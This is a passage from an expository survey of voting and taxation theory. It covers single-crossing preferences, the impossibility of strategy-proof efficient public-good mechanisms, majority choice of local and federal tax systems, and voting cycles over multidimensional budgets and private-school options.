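In a large electorate with independent types and linear utilities, one fixed threshold is almost as good as the best rule. Gershkov and colleagues show that this threshold equals the share of people whose type is below the mean. If mean income exceeds median income, this share is above one half.

They apply this to decisions where richer people want a higher level. If incomes follow a lognormal distribution and the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, is 0.45, stopping at a lower level requires a majority of about two-thirds, so slightly more than a third of voters can push the level up.

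How much the median loses depends on how skewed the types are. In their model of a public good with equally shared costs, a simple majority achieves a fraction

(m/μ)(2 − m/μ)

of the greatest possible total benefit, where m is the median type and μ is the mean. A median equal to 80% of the mean still achieves 96%. At 50%, the figure is 75%.

These recommendations depend on how one compares different people's gains, which single crossing does not determine. In the five-household example, dividing each household's utility by its type would not change anyone's ranking, so the same rules would still be strategy-proof. But the best thresholds would fall from four to three for A and from three to two for B. Adding up gains in dollars gives full weight to what rich households are willing to pay, even if a dollar matters less to them.

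The independence assumption also matters. A crime wave could raise everyone's demand for patrols at once, and a threshold that suits quiet years might then be wrong in dangerous ones. Gershkov and colleagues find that in such cases the thresholds may have to vary between options even with a very large electorate.

### Why honest rules cannot also be efficient

Personal payments can reveal how strongly people feel about the public good, which the voting rules cannot do, but the payments must also add up to its cost.

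Suppose two households share a public good g that costs g²/2, and household i gets θᵢg minus its payment. The efficient level is g = θ₁ + θ₂, where the households' combined value for one more unit equals its cost. Efficiency also requires the payments to cover the cost exactly, since any surplus would be money the households could have used.

Hold the second household's report fixed. The first household then faces a menu on which g rises with its reported type. Honesty requires each small increase in g to cost what it is worth to the type that receives it, so the payment rises by θ₁ per unit. Adding up these increases gives

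t₁ = θ₁²/2 + k₁(θ₂),

where k₁ can depend only on the other household's report. In the same way, t₂ = θ₂²/2 + k₂(θ₁). The cost of the public good is

(θ₁ + θ₂)²/2 = θ₁²/2 + θ₂²/2 + θ₁θ₂,

so the payments cover it exactly only if k₁(θ₂) + k₂(θ₁) = θ₁θ₂.

No functions k₁ and k₂ can satisfy this equation. If both types are 1, k₁(1) + k₂(1) must be 1, and if both are 2, k₁(2) + k₂(2) must be 4, so these four terms add up to 5. But if one type is 1 and the other is 2, k₁(1) + k₂(2) and k₁(2) + k₂(1) must each be 2, so the same four terms must also add up to 4.

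Payments of this form are called Groves mechanisms. Moreno and Moscoso point out that these mechanisms do not usually balance the budget. With three or more households and this cost function, the k terms can be chosen to cover the cost, because each can depend on the reports of several other households. But some households may then be worse off than without the public good.

A household with θ = 0 gets nothing from the good, so it cannot be charged if nobody may end up worse off. Its k term therefore cannot be positive. Since that term does not depend on the household's own report, no type pays more than θ²/2. If three households each have θ = 1, the efficient level is 3 and costs 4.5, but together they pay at most 1.5.

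Luis Corchón and José Rueda-Llano prove a more general result in *Differentiable Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Private and Public Goods* (2008). For two people, no smooth mechanism (one whose outcome is a differentiable function of people's preferences) is both strategy-proof and efficient while leaving each person with some of both the private and the public good. The last requirement matters because a dictator can get an efficient outcome by taking everything the other person has. With more people, the impossibility remains if the mechanism may not make anyone worse off. In an earlier version, *Strategy-Proof Mechanisms With Private And Public Goods* (2004), they also prove it for the case where nobody may envy anyone else's allocation.

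Their result holds even for small sets of possible preferences. Goswami notes that the preferences in their model satisfy the single-crossing property, so a single ordering of types does not remove the conflict between strategy-proofness and efficiency. *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency for Small Domains of Preferences over Public Goods* shows the same conflict for two people with linear preferences over one private and one public good.

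A town that wants honest reports therefore has to give something up. The median rule with equal tax shares usually doesn't produce the efficient level of the public good, and a Groves mechanism usually doesn't balance the budget.

### Admission fees alongside income taxes

If the town may not make anyone worse off, it can pay for an excludable public good by charging only the people who use it. Suppose households value a pool at between $0 and $100 a year, spread evenly, and the pool costs $20 per household. A compulsory charge of $20 would produce an average net benefit of $30, but a fifth of households would lose. An admission fee of about $28 would also cover the cost, and nobody would lose. The fee would keep out 28% of households, although admitting them would cost nothing, and the average net benefit would fall to about $26, compared with zero if there were no pool.

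In *Optimal Income Taxation, Public-Goods Provision and Public-Sector Pricing*, Hellwig (2008) asks whether such fees are still useful when the government can also tax income. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1976 that a well-designed income tax makes taxes and charges on particular goods unnecessary, but they assumed that people differ only in earning ability. In Hellwig's model, people also differ in how much they value each public good.

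If the government could charge everyone the same amount and did not care about inequality, it would need neither fees nor income taxes. But Hellwig finds that the best policy uses both when equal charges would leave some people worse off than they would be outside the scheme. In the pool example, the loss from excluding people rises with the square of the fee, so a small cut in a high fee does more good than the same cut in a low one. The first dollars of income tax do little to discourage work. The government should adjust both until the last dollar raised from each causes the same loss.

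Fees can also serve redistribution. Hellwig shows that a government sufficiently averse to inequality should use fees to transfer money from people who enjoy a public good to those who do not care for it.

People in this model differ in several traits, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale. Hellwig recovers a ranking for each trait by assuming that the government cannot stop people from trading admission tickets. Trading leaves one price for each facility's ticket, so whether someone goes to the pool, for example, depends only on how much they value it. Together with a single-crossing condition on preferences over work and consumption, this implies that how much a person produces depends only on earning ability. The incentive constraints then separate into problems with one trait each. If the government could prevent resale, a discounted ticket for several facilities might do better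 than separate fees, but the constraints would no longer separate this way.

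## Models of taxation in which the condition holds

In the examples so far, a household's type was its willingness to pay for the public good. In most models of taxation, households share one utility function and differ in income. The utility function and what the government taxes determine whether income puts households in a single order, and whether the rich or the poor are the higher types.

### When income orders preferences

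Suppose a town pays for its public good with a proportional income tax at rate t. A household with income y consumes c = (1 − t)y and gets utility u(c, g). A small rise in the tax rate costs it y dollars of consumption per unit of tax, so the slope of its indifference curve, the extra public good it needs per unit of extra tax, is

y × u_c/u_g,

where u_c and u_g are the marginal utilities of consumption and the public good.

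Income affects this slope in opposite ways. A richer household pays more for each percentage point of tax, but it usually values a dollar less relative to the public good, so u_c/u_g is smaller. Let e be the elasticity of u_c/u_g with respect to consumption, c, so that the ratio changes by e% when c rises by 1%. At a given tax rate, 1% more income means 1% more consumption, so the slope changes by about (1 + e)%.

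If e is above −1 at every level of consumption and the public good, the slope rises with income, so poorer households are the higher types and want more spending. If e is below −1 everywhere, richer households are the higher types. If e is exactly −1 everywhere, all households rank all policy pairs the same way, whatever their income.

The table shows the favourite tax rates of three households when each dollar of revenue per household buys one unit of the public good. In every row, the weight on the public good is set so that the middle household prefers 20%.

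| Utility | e | Income $25,000 | Income $50,000 | Income $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-linear, c + 10 ln g | 0 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| CES, σ = 2 | −0.5 | 33% | 20% | 11% |
| Cobb–Douglas | −1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| CES, σ = 0.5 | −2 | 15% | 20% | 26% |

With the quasi-linear utility, where c and g are in thousands of dollars, an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, so only the size of the tax bill matters. CES utility has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ, between private consumption and the public good, so u_c/u_g is proportional to (g/c)^(1/σ) and e = −1/σ. Poorer households want more spending than richer ones when the two goods are close substitutes, and less when they are not. Cobb–Douglas utility is the case σ = 1.

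Under the income tax, a household with 1% more income also pays 1% more for each unit of the public good, so it wants more of the good only if its demand responds more strongly to income than to price. A uniform tax in dollars charges everyone the same price. The factor y then drops out of the slope, and richer households want more whenever u_c/u_g falls with consumption. Changing the tax from a fixed sum to a share of income can therefore reverse the order of types even if tastes stay the same.

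Everyone agrees whenever utility is an increasing function of c × v(g), where v is any increasing function, because u_c/u_g is then proportional to 1/c. Cobb–Douglas utility is a special case.

If e is above −1 at some levels of consumption and below it at others, income may not order households at all. Suppose utility is v(g) − exp(−c/50), with consumption in thousands of dollars, so that e = −c/50. At a tax rate of zero, the increase in the public good that the $100,000 household needs to accept a slightly higher tax is about 11% smaller than the increase the $25,000 household needs. At a rate of 20%, it is about 20% larger, so the order of the two households reverses, as it did for Edge and its neighbours.

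### Early models of voting on taxes

The income tax that Romer studied in 1975, and Roberts later, funds an equal transfer r instead of a public good. A household with earnings y loses y per unit increase in the tax rate m, since a small change in its working hours has no first-order effect on its utility. It needs y more in transfers to compensate, so the slope of its indifference curve in m and r equals its earnings. Poorer households are therefore the higher types. But earnings depend on the tax, which is why Roberts needed to assume hierarchical adherence. Romer had kept preferences single-peaked by limiting the range of taxes.

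Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard used the same model in 1981 to explain the size of government. Suppose working l hours has a utility cost of l²/2 and a worker of skill n earns nl. The worker chooses l = (1 − m)n, so earnings shrink as the tax rises. If median earnings are a fraction q of mean earnings, with q below 1, the median household's favourite rate is

m = (1 − q)/(2 − q).

The tax rate is 17% when the median income is 80% of the mean and 33% when it is half the mean. The model predicts higher taxes where the median is further below the mean. According to Berliant and Boyer, later research found that this prediction explained little, and economists added motives such as hopes of upward mobility and a concern for fairness.

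Models of local government used the condition to explain how people sort into communities. In 1977 Frank Westhoff studied several communities that each choose an income tax and a public good. Dennis Epple, Radu Filimon and Thomas Romer added housing markets and a property tax in 1984. Both models relied on single-peaked preferences for the voting. Under single crossing, if one community has higher taxes and more of the public good than another, the higher types choose it.

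Epple and Romer combined the two uses in 1991. In their model, residents vote on a property tax that pays for transfers, and they anticipate who will move in or out as a result. Preferences need not be single-peaked in this setting, so Epple and Romer adapted Roberts's argument, using single crossing to show that a voting equilibrium exists.

### Three taxes and two composite goods

All these models leave voters with essentially one choice, because once they set the tax, the budget determines the transfer or the public good. In *Majority Choice of Tax Systems in Single- and Multi-Jurisdictional Economies*, Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2015) instead let voters choose a property tax, an income tax and a lump-sum transfer together, and the budget then determines the public good, g. The transfer can be negative, which makes it a head tax, the same sum from every household.

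Households differ only in income. They rent housing, h, from landlords who live elsewhere and spend the rest of their money on other goods, b. Their utility is

v(g) × u(h, b),

where doubling both h and b doubles u. With an income tax at rate m and a transfer r, a household has

y[1 − (1 + γ)m] + r

to spend. The number γ measures the cost of avoiding tax, for instance by taking pay in forms that the government does not tax. Because of γ, households lose more than the government collects.

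A household with twice as much to spend buys twice as much of both goods and gets twice as much u. Its best choice therefore gives it u equal to its spending money times w(p), where p is the rent including property tax and w(p) is the amount of u that one dollar buys. Multiplying by v(g) gives the household's utility from a tax system:

yΓ + Ω,

with Γ = v(g)w(p)[1 − (1 + γ)m] and Ω = v(g)w(p)r.

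Calabrese and colleagues call Γ and Ω composite public goods. Γ is the value of a dollar of one's own income after accounting for taxes, rents and the public good, and Ω is the value of the transfer, which is the same for everyone. Voters foresee how rents and public spending will respond, so each combination of taxes gives them one pair of Γ and Ω.

With Ω on the horizontal axis and Γ on the vertical, a household's indifference curves are straight lines with slope −1/y. Richer households have flatter lines because they need less Γ to make up for a loss of Ω. If we treat a loss of Ω as the tax and Γ as the public good it funds, this ordering of slopes is the single-crossing condition, with richer households as the higher types.

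By the representative voter theorem, the median-income household therefore decides the vote. The linear form gives a quick proof. Let Γ* and Ω* be the values under that household's favourite tax system, and Γ and Ω those under any other feasible one. A household with income y gains

y(Γ* − Γ) + (Ω* − Ω)

from the median household's favourite. This expression is a straight line in y and is not negative at the median income, so on at least one side of the median it is not negative anywhere. The alternative therefore cannot win a majority.

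Suppose the public good costs $5,000 per household, rents do not change and γ is 0.25. The community starts with a head tax of $5,000 and considers an income tax of 10%. The income tax costs each household 12.5% of its income. With a mean income of $67,392, it raises about $6,550 per household, enough to replace the head tax with a transfer of about $1,550. Households with incomes below about $52,400 gain. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% costs each household another 12.5% of its income but raises only about $6,080 more per household, because people avoid more tax. Only households with incomes below about $48,700 gain from this increase. A household with the median income of $49,276 would support the first increase and oppose the second.

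Even if a state banned head taxes or capped the property tax, the median household would still decide among the remaining options. If the community has neither a transfer nor a head tax, Ω is zero and everybody wants the largest Γ. This matches the earlier result for e = −1, since utility is again private consumption times a function of the public good. In this model, people disagree because of the lump sum, which matters more to the poor than to the rich.

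### The taxes that the median household chooses

The median household's choice depends on how its income compares with the mean and on who bears each tax. Suppose nobody avoids income tax and housing supply responds without limit to rents. If the median income is below the mean, the median household chooses a 100% income tax and shares out the revenue left after paying for the public good. If the median is above the mean, it chooses only a head tax. When housing supply responds little to rents, it also wants a property tax, because landlords then bear part of the cost.

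To study less extreme cases, Calabrese and colleagues calibrated the model to the United States. They used a lognormal income distribution with a mean of $67,392 and a median of $49,276, both from the 2010 census. They chose Cobb–Douglas preferences, under which households would spend 20% of their money on housing and 9% on local public goods if they could buy both privately. In the baseline, a 1% rise in rents net of tax increases the housing supply by 3%.

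| Case | Public good per household | Transfer | Income tax | Property tax, as a share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, γ = 0.247 | $4,799 | $9,415 | 11% | 85% |
| Little avoidance, γ = 0.05 | $5,294 | $35,608 | 57% | 56% |
| More avoidance, γ = 0.30 | $4,784 | $5,149 | 4% | 90% |
| Less responsive housing supply | $4,954 | $11,041 | 11% | 129% |
| Households own their homes | $4,642 | $7,755 | 11% | 53% |

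In the baseline, the transfer is about 14% of mean income, twice what the community spends on the public good. Income and property taxes each raise about half the revenue. Home owners choose a lower property tax than renters do because owners would bear the loss from a fall in house prices, whereas an absent landlord would bear it on a rented home.

Calabrese and colleagues set γ so that the baseline would produce an income tax of 11.4%, their estimate of the average federal rate in 2010, so the model's income tax of 11% is not evidence for it. The result is also sensitive to γ, since raising γ from 0.247 to 0.30 cuts the tax from 11% to 4%. The property tax, at 85% of rent, is less realistic. It amounts to roughly 9% of a home's value a year, while Calabrese and colleagues report actual rates of about 0.2% to 4% in American localities.

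### When households can move

Calabrese and colleagues then divide the same economy into a city and two suburbs. Households choose a community, vote on its taxes and can move afterwards at no cost. Since each community offers one pair of Γ and Ω, single crossing also determines who lives where. If the communities offer different values of Γ, the one with the highest Γ attracts the richest households, and each community contains households in a single unbroken range of incomes.

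| Baseline with renters | City | Middle suburb | Rich suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of households | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Mean income | $24,950 | $62,950 | $162,849 |
| Public good per household | $2,154 | $6,333 | $17,015 |
| Head tax | $333 | $3,913 | $12,282 |
| Income tax | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The income tax and the transfers disappear, although the median income in both suburbs is still below the mean. The head tax keeps poorer households out of a rich suburb, whereas under property taxes they could move in, rent small homes and enjoy an expensive public good for little tax. Compared with the single community, average spending on the public good rises from $4,799 to $6,798, but households in the city get less than half what they had before.

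If nobody can move after the vote, Calabrese and colleagues find only equilibria in which all three communities have the same mix of incomes and the same taxes. A suburb of rich households would vote for redistribution among its residents, so the poor, expecting this, would settle there from the start.

The option to move also complicates the vote. Residents who would leave under a proposed tax system judge it by how well off they would be elsewhere, so they may vote for it even when comparing Γ and Ω in their own community predicts that they would vote against it. The median household's choice still wins if the number of residents who switch in this way is smaller than the number of votes it can lose without being defeated. Calabrese and colleagues do not prove that this is always so, but they check it in each equilibrium they compute.

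The separation of rich and poor depends heavily on the head tax. If the law limits it to 5% of spending on the public good, 61% of households live in the richest suburb and only 12% in the city. If the law bans it, the separation collapses. This is awkward for the model, because American localities generally have no power to levy head taxes. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that zoning rules can have a similar effect, since a minimum home size forces every resident to pay a minimum property tax. They add that this works less well for renters, who also want a property tax to shift costs to landlords.

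### How much rests on the utility function

Reducing three taxes to two composite goods requires utility to rise in proportion to spending money, so u must double when h and b double. Households at every income therefore spend the same share of their money on housing. Calabrese and colleagues consider this reasonable because housing demand is estimated to rise almost in proportion to income. The reduction still works after adding a constant to u or taxing other consumption, because utility remains linear in income.

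Differences in taste are harder to include. If households also differ in how much they care about housing or the public good, the same taxes give them different values of Γ and Ω, and they no longer compare the same two goods. Calabrese and colleagues can restore a voting equilibrium if every taste group has a convex set of options and each policy change moves the composite goods in the same direction for all groups. In the Cobb–Douglas case, households may differ in their taste for housing if its supply is perfectly elastic and the community uses only income and head taxes. These requirements rule out many of the choices that made the model interesting, and few other utility functions allow a similar reduction.

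### A federal tax above the local ones

In the United States, the federal government does most of the redistribution. Calabrese, Epple and Romano (2018), in *Majority Choice of Taxation and Redistribution in a Federation*, add a federal income tax that pays for equal transfers. The whole population votes on the federal rate, then households choose communities and vote on local taxes. Some households can move again after the local vote.

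Once the federal rate is set, utility within a community still has the form yΓ + Ω, where Γ includes the sum of the federal and local income taxes and Ω includes the sum of the two transfers. The household with the median income in each community therefore decides the community's local taxes, whatever the federal rate.

The federal vote is more difficult because a household expects to live in whichever community will suit it best. Its utility under a federal rate is therefore the highest of several values of yΓ + Ω, one for each community. Plotted against income, each value is a straight line, and the highest values at each income form a line that bends upwards wherever households switch communities. Two such bent lines can cross several times, whereas straight lines cross at most once, so the rich and the poor might both prefer one federal rate while people in the middle prefer another.

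Calabrese and colleagues give two conditions that together exclude this by ensuring that the median household's favourite federal rate wins. Any higher rate must hurt the richest household and every household above the median that is indifferent between two neighbouring communities. Any lower rate must hurt the poorest household and every such household below the median. Checking these households is enough because utility under the median household's favourite rate is a straight line between any two neighbouring ones. Utility under another rate can only bend upwards, so if it is lower at both ends, it is lower everywhere in between. With three communities and the median household in the middle one, only four households need checking. Both conditions hold in the calibrated model.

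In this model, the federal government redistributes and local governments hardly do. When the law limits head taxes, the suburbs pay for their public goods with property taxes alone, and the central city adds a small income tax and modest transfers. These taxes are closer to American practice than the head taxes of the earlier model.

Calabrese and colleagues find little local redistribution even when nobody can move after the local vote. Households have already sorted themselves by income, so the median income in each community is close to the mean, and the median household has little to gain from sharing. A local tax for redistribution would also come on top of the federal tax and the taxes that pay for the public good, and the extra waste would exceed the gain. Across the whole country, the gap between median and mean income is larger, so the median voter does want redistribution. The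 traditional explanation for the lack of local redistribution relies on households moving. George Stigler argued in 1957 that if 99 communities taxed the rich to help the poor, the rich could gather in the hundredth.

### Income taxes of any shape

All these models use a constant tax rate, although most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates. Berliant and Gouveia (2025) pointed out that if voters can propose any schedule, one that taxes the median voter slightly more and everyone else less can usually beat the median voter's favourite. For example, in a town of three households with different incomes, charging the middle household $200 more and each of the others $100 less raises the same revenue and wins by two votes to one.

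One response is to allow only tax schedules that cross at most once, so that any change helps people on one side of some income and hurts those on the other. Gans and Smart took this approach, using an earlier result that links single crossing to comparisons of after-tax inequality. Berliant and Boyer caution that this result treats pre-tax incomes as fixed, whereas people change how much they earn when the tax changes. Some of the income distributions being compared could therefore never arise.

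Berliant and Gouveia (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Nonlinear Income Taxation*, derive the restriction from the government's budget. In their model, the government must decide which taxes to allow when it knows only the number of taxpayers and the range of their possible abilities. It must provide the efficient level of the public good, whose cost depends on the taxpayers' actual abilities, so it allows only taxes that would raise enough revenue whatever those abilities turn out to be.

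Suppose there are five taxpayers with abilities between 16 and 64, measured as what each could earn in thousands of dollars, and that, for now, taxes don't affect how much they work. The cost of the efficient public good rises with the square root of total ability, S, as in one of Berliant and Gouveia's examples, and here it equals √(5S), also in thousands. Five people of ability 36 then need to raise $30,000, or $6,000 each, and five of ability 49 need to raise $7,000 each.

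The tax 3 + w/12, where w is a taxpayer's ability, always raises enough. It collects exactly the required amount when average ability is 36 and more otherwise. It is the tangent at 36 to the curve √w, which gives the cost per person when everyone has ability w. The tangent at 49 is the tax 3.5 + w/14. The two taxes cross once, at an ability of 42. The first is lower below 42 and higher above it.

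The requirement that a tax raise enough from every possible group of taxpayers also rules out an alternative that charges the median voter more and everyone else less. Suppose the town charges a person of ability w a tax of 3 + w/12, and someone proposes raising the tax at an ability of 36 and lowering it at all others. The taxpayers could have abilities of 24, 30, 40, 42 and 44, which average 36. The original tax would raise exactly the 30 they need, so the proposed one would fall short. The government must therefore exclude the proposal, even if the actual taxpayers include someone of ability 36 whose higher tax would make up the difference.

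The government can observe earnings but not ability, so Berliant and Gouveia next look for an income tax under which people of each ability choose to earn an amount on which they owe the intended tax. Of the many income taxes that do this, one is at least as good for everyone as any other. They prove that any two of these best taxes also cross at most once. Indifference curves over earnings before and after tax satisfy single crossing too, so the median-ability taxpayer's favourite tax beats every other allowed tax in a majority vote.

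This argument needs several assumptions about preferences. Berliant and Gouveia (2026), in a later version of the paper, list three key ones: utility is linear in consumption, it is the sum of separate terms for consumption, work and the public good, and the benefit of the public good is a person's type times a function common to everyone. The efficient level of the public good then depends only on the sum of the types. A further condition on the curvature of the benefit makes the cost rise at a decreasing rate as that sum grows, so the tangents lie above the cost curve. A person's type therefore has to measure both how much they can earn and how much they value the public good.

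Berliant and Gouveia assume that the government provides the efficient level of the public good, rather than letting people vote on it separately. A lower level might reduce the waste caused by the income tax, but they argue that people who had already worked and paid their taxes would agree to contribute more until the good reached its efficient level. If the value of the public good depended on how much people consumed or worked, the efficient level would depend on the tax. People would then have a second issue to vote on, and there would usually be no Condorcet winner.

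The result also depends on how the government treats uncertainty. Berliant and Gouveia note that if the government had to raise enough revenue only on average, a single budget constraint would replace the many, and the taxes would probably no longer cross just once. The same problem arises with a very large population whose mix of abilities the government knows exactly. But in a small group, the probabilities of different abilities make no difference. The government must plan for a group of five people of the highest ability even if it thinks such a group is almost impossible, and it must not relax this requirement based on what it learns about the taxpayers from their votes.

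The winning tax has a marginal rate of zero for a person of the highest possible ability, a familiar result in the theory of optimal income taxation. The winning tax therefore can't have a constant rate, as taxes do in Romer's and Roberts's models, unless that rate is zero and there is a head tax. The result also fits poorly with actual income taxes, whose rates seldom fall to zero at the top.

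## Counterexamples with more policies or more traits

In the models above, majority voting over several taxes was stable because every combination of taxes reduced to a trade-off between two composite goods, and households could be ordered by income according to how they made that trade-off. Many choices don't reduce to a single trade-off. Voting cycles can return when a town has to divide a budget among several services, when some families stop using the public service, or when a tax schedule treats each income differently.

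### Three services and one budget

Suppose the town has fixed its tax, which pays for three units of service a year, and must divide them among roads, parks and libraries. Each household's utility is a weighted sum of the three amounts.

| Household | Weights on roads, parks, libraries | a = (2, 1, 0) | b = (0, 2, 1) | c = (1, 0, 2) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | a, c, b |
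| Gardener | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | b, a, c |
| Reader | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 | c, b, a |

Plan b beats a, a beats c, and c beats b, each by two votes to one.

The version of the single-crossing condition that compares larger and smaller options does not prevent this, because none of the three plans is larger than another under the product order. The households therefore satisfy the condition trivially. Rothstein's condition, which requires only a single order of the voters, does exclude them. Only Driver prefers a to b, only Gardener prefers b to c, and only Reader prefers c to a, so none of them can be in the middle of the order.

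A majority always wants a change, even if the council can divide the budget in other proportions. Two households gain when money moves from roads to libraries, two gain when it moves from libraries to parks, and two gain when it moves from parks to roads. Every budget spends something on at least one of these services, so at least one of these moves is always possible.

Making tastes more similar doesn't remove the cycle either. Because each plan provides three units in total, the rankings depend only on how the weights differ from one-third. Driver's weights could be 0.336, 0.333 and 0.331, with the same numbers rotated for the other two households, and the cycle would be the same. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that for policies with several dimensions, the conditions then known to prevent cycles were incompatible with even very modest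 differences of taste, and probably not much less restrictive than unanimity.

### What the instability theorems claim

Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a stable point requires a strict symmetry among voters. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a policy with several dimensions. A point inside the feasible set that is the favourite of at most one voter can be a Condorcet winner only if it is one voter's favourite and the others form pairs who want to move in exactly opposite directions. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended this to a continuum of voters. For every cone of directions, as many voters must want to move into the cone as into the opposite one. Driver, Gardener and Reader want to move in directions 120 degrees apart, so no two of them want to move in opposite directions.

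A small change in one voter's preferences can break the symmetry and leave no stable budget. Suppose five households vote on spending for parks and libraries, in units of $100,000, and each prefers whichever budget is closer to its favourite. Four have their favourites at the corners of a square, (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4), and the fifth favours the centre, (2, 2). The centre then beats every other budget. But if the fifth household wants $20,000 more for parks, so that its favourite is (2.2, 2), no budget is stable. For example, the old winner loses to (2.1, 2), and the fifth household's new favourite loses to (2.1, 2.1), each by three votes to two. *The Generic Existence of a Core for q-Rules* makes the same objection to relying on Plott's stable point, which even the slightest change in preferences may eliminate.

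McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when there is no stable point, a sequence of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. He assumed only that people have continuous utility functions and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. He noted that whoever sets the agenda can therefore reach almost any result, including one that everyone likes less than some alternative.

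For example, suppose the town starts with plan a, and each new proposal delivers 10% less than the last because of waste. The reduced version of b gives Gardener 1.35 instead of 0.8 and Reader 0.72 instead of 0.7, so it beats a. A version of c reduced by 19% then wins with the votes of Driver and Reader, and a version of a reduced by 27% beats that with the votes of Driver and Gardener. After three votes, the town pays the same tax but gets 27% less of each service in its original plan.

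Norman Schofield's *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (1983) showed how many dimensions produce this instability. If preferences are smooth, almost every electorate with an odd number of voters lacks a Condorcet winner once the policy has at least two dimensions, and the same is true for an even number of voters once it has at least three. With one more dimension in each case, voting cycles come arbitrarily close to every policy. Jeffrey Banks later found an error in some of the proofs behind such dimension counts, but the numbers for simple majority voting still hold.

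In two dimensions, a winner is more stable when the number of voters is even, because ties protect it. If only the four households at the corners of the square vote, the centre is a Condorcet winner. If one household's favourite changes slightly, there is still a winner, at the point where the new diagonals cross. *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* (Bhattacharya and Ciardiello, 2026) studies the case where an even number of voters prefer nearer policies and exactly one policy is stable, inside the feasible set. This winner may not beat some policies in a direct vote, but a finite series of majority votes leads to it from any starting point.

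These theorems are consistent with the stable vote on a tax and a public good, even though that vote has two dimensions. The town's budget puts a boundary on its choices, and its undominated pairs all lie on that boundary. In *Structural Instability of the Core*, McKelvey and Schofield show that a policy space with a boundary needs one more dimension than a space without one before a Condorcet winner almost always disappears. With an odd number of voters, it needs three.

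McKelvey's "in general" also allows exceptions, including single-crossing preferences over taxes and public goods. Every household wants a lower tax and more of the public good, so their preferred directions of change all lie within a quarter-turn, with one household's direction in the middle. By the representative voter theorem, the majority relation over the whole plane is the median type's ranking, so no sequence of votes can lead to a pair that this type likes less than the starting point. When the town divides money among three services, however, the preferred directions can span a full circle.

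The theorems also do not cover who would propose the plans along a damaging path, or whether voters would see where it was leading. They show that honest majority voting does not by itself prevent such a path.

### Households that can go private

A cycle can also arise with one tax and one public good if some households have an alternative to the public service. Suppose a school district chooses among packages A = (1, 1), B = (3, 4) and C = (6, 9), where the second number is now the quality of the public schools. A household of type θ again gets θ√g − t. A private school offers the same quality as C for a fee of 5.8, but families who use it still pay the tax.

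| Household | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | A, B, C |
| Type 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 | B, C, A |
| Type 4, public school only | 3 | 5 | 6 | C, B, A |
| Type 4, with the private option | 5.2 | 5 | 6 | C, A, B |

Without the private school, type 2.8 is the median and B wins. With the private school, type 4 would choose it under A and use the public schools under B or C. Type 4 then ranks B last, because it would pay more tax than under A for schools that are only slightly better for it than the private one. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The single-crossing condition fails because type 2.8 prefers B to A, but type 4 prefers A to B.

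Epple and Romano (1996), in *Ends against the middle*, studied this problem for households that differ in income and found two cases. In the first, richer families in public schools want less public spending than poorer ones, so families who choose private schools join the low-spending end of the existing order. A majority voting equilibrium then always exists, and the household with the median income decides it.

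If richer families in public schools want more spending, the poorest and richest households both want lower taxes, the poorest because they have little money to spare and the richest because they use private schools. Middle-income households, whose children are in public schools, want more spending. In equilibrium the two sides must be the same size, so the pivotal household has an income below the median. For example, if the richest 12% use private schools, the next 50% must be the households that want more spending, so the pivotal household is at the 38th percentile of income.

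This balance is necessary for an equilibrium but not sufficient. It rules out small changes in spending, but a large increase might bring the richest families back to the public schools, and they would then vote for it, as type 4 votes for C over A. Glomm and Ravikumar's *Opting out of publicly provided services* gives conditions under which an equilibrium still exists.

The difficulty arises because households must give up the public service to use the private one. In *Public Provision of Private Goods* (Epple and Romano, 1996), households can instead add private purchases to what the government provides. Extra public provision then always saves them money or increases what they get, and an equilibrium exists under standard assumptions. A majority also prefers this mixed system to using only the market or only the government.

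With vouchers for private schools, the district must choose a tax, spending per pupil and the size of the voucher, and balancing the budget leaves two of these free. Epple and Romano (2012), in *On The Political Economy Of Educational Vouchers*, therefore model an election instead of looking for a policy that can beat every other. Voters elect one of themselves, knowing that the winner will choose their own favourite policy. Each income then contributes a single candidate policy, and in the cases they compute, one of these policies is a Condorcet winner.

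A voucher can win support from families who stay in public schools. Suppose the district spends $10,000 per pupil and 10 children already attend private schools. If 10 more leave because of a $4,000 voucher, the district saves $60,000 on them and pays $40,000 to the children who were already private, so it can cut the tax or spend more on each remaining pupil. If only five more leave, the district loses $10,000. Epple and Romano's model predicts no voucher for the income distribution of the United States, but a positive voucher for the narrower distributions of Denmark and Douglas County, Colorado. Denmark has a national voucher programme, and Douglas County's school board had recently approved vouchers when Epple and Romano wrote. They do not claim that the model explains why places adopt or reject vouchers.

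### Taxes that single out the middle

When tax rates vary with income, voters at both ends of the income distribution can similarly outvote the middle. The median voter's favourite schedule loses to one that taxes the middle more and everyone else less, an example Bierbrauer and Boyer (2015) also discuss in *Efficiency, Welfare, and Political Competition*. The two schedules cross twice, once on each side of the median.

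This happens even though tastes in Bierbrauer and Boyer's model are well ordered, since higher types always gain more from an increase in the publicly provided good. But a policy gives each type a different bundle. Voters judge the policy only by the bundle for their own type, and politicians can change that bundle separately from the others. So types can be ordered in their preferences over bundles without being ordered in their preferences over policies. With a constant tax rate and equal transfers, politicians cannot target the middle in this way, because any two such schedules cross at most once.

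Limiting which schedules can be proposed can make the median voter decisive again. Ailsa Röell, and also Craig Brett and John Weymark, assume that each candidate can offer only their own favourite schedule, as in the model of vouchers. The schedule that the median-income voter prefers then wins.

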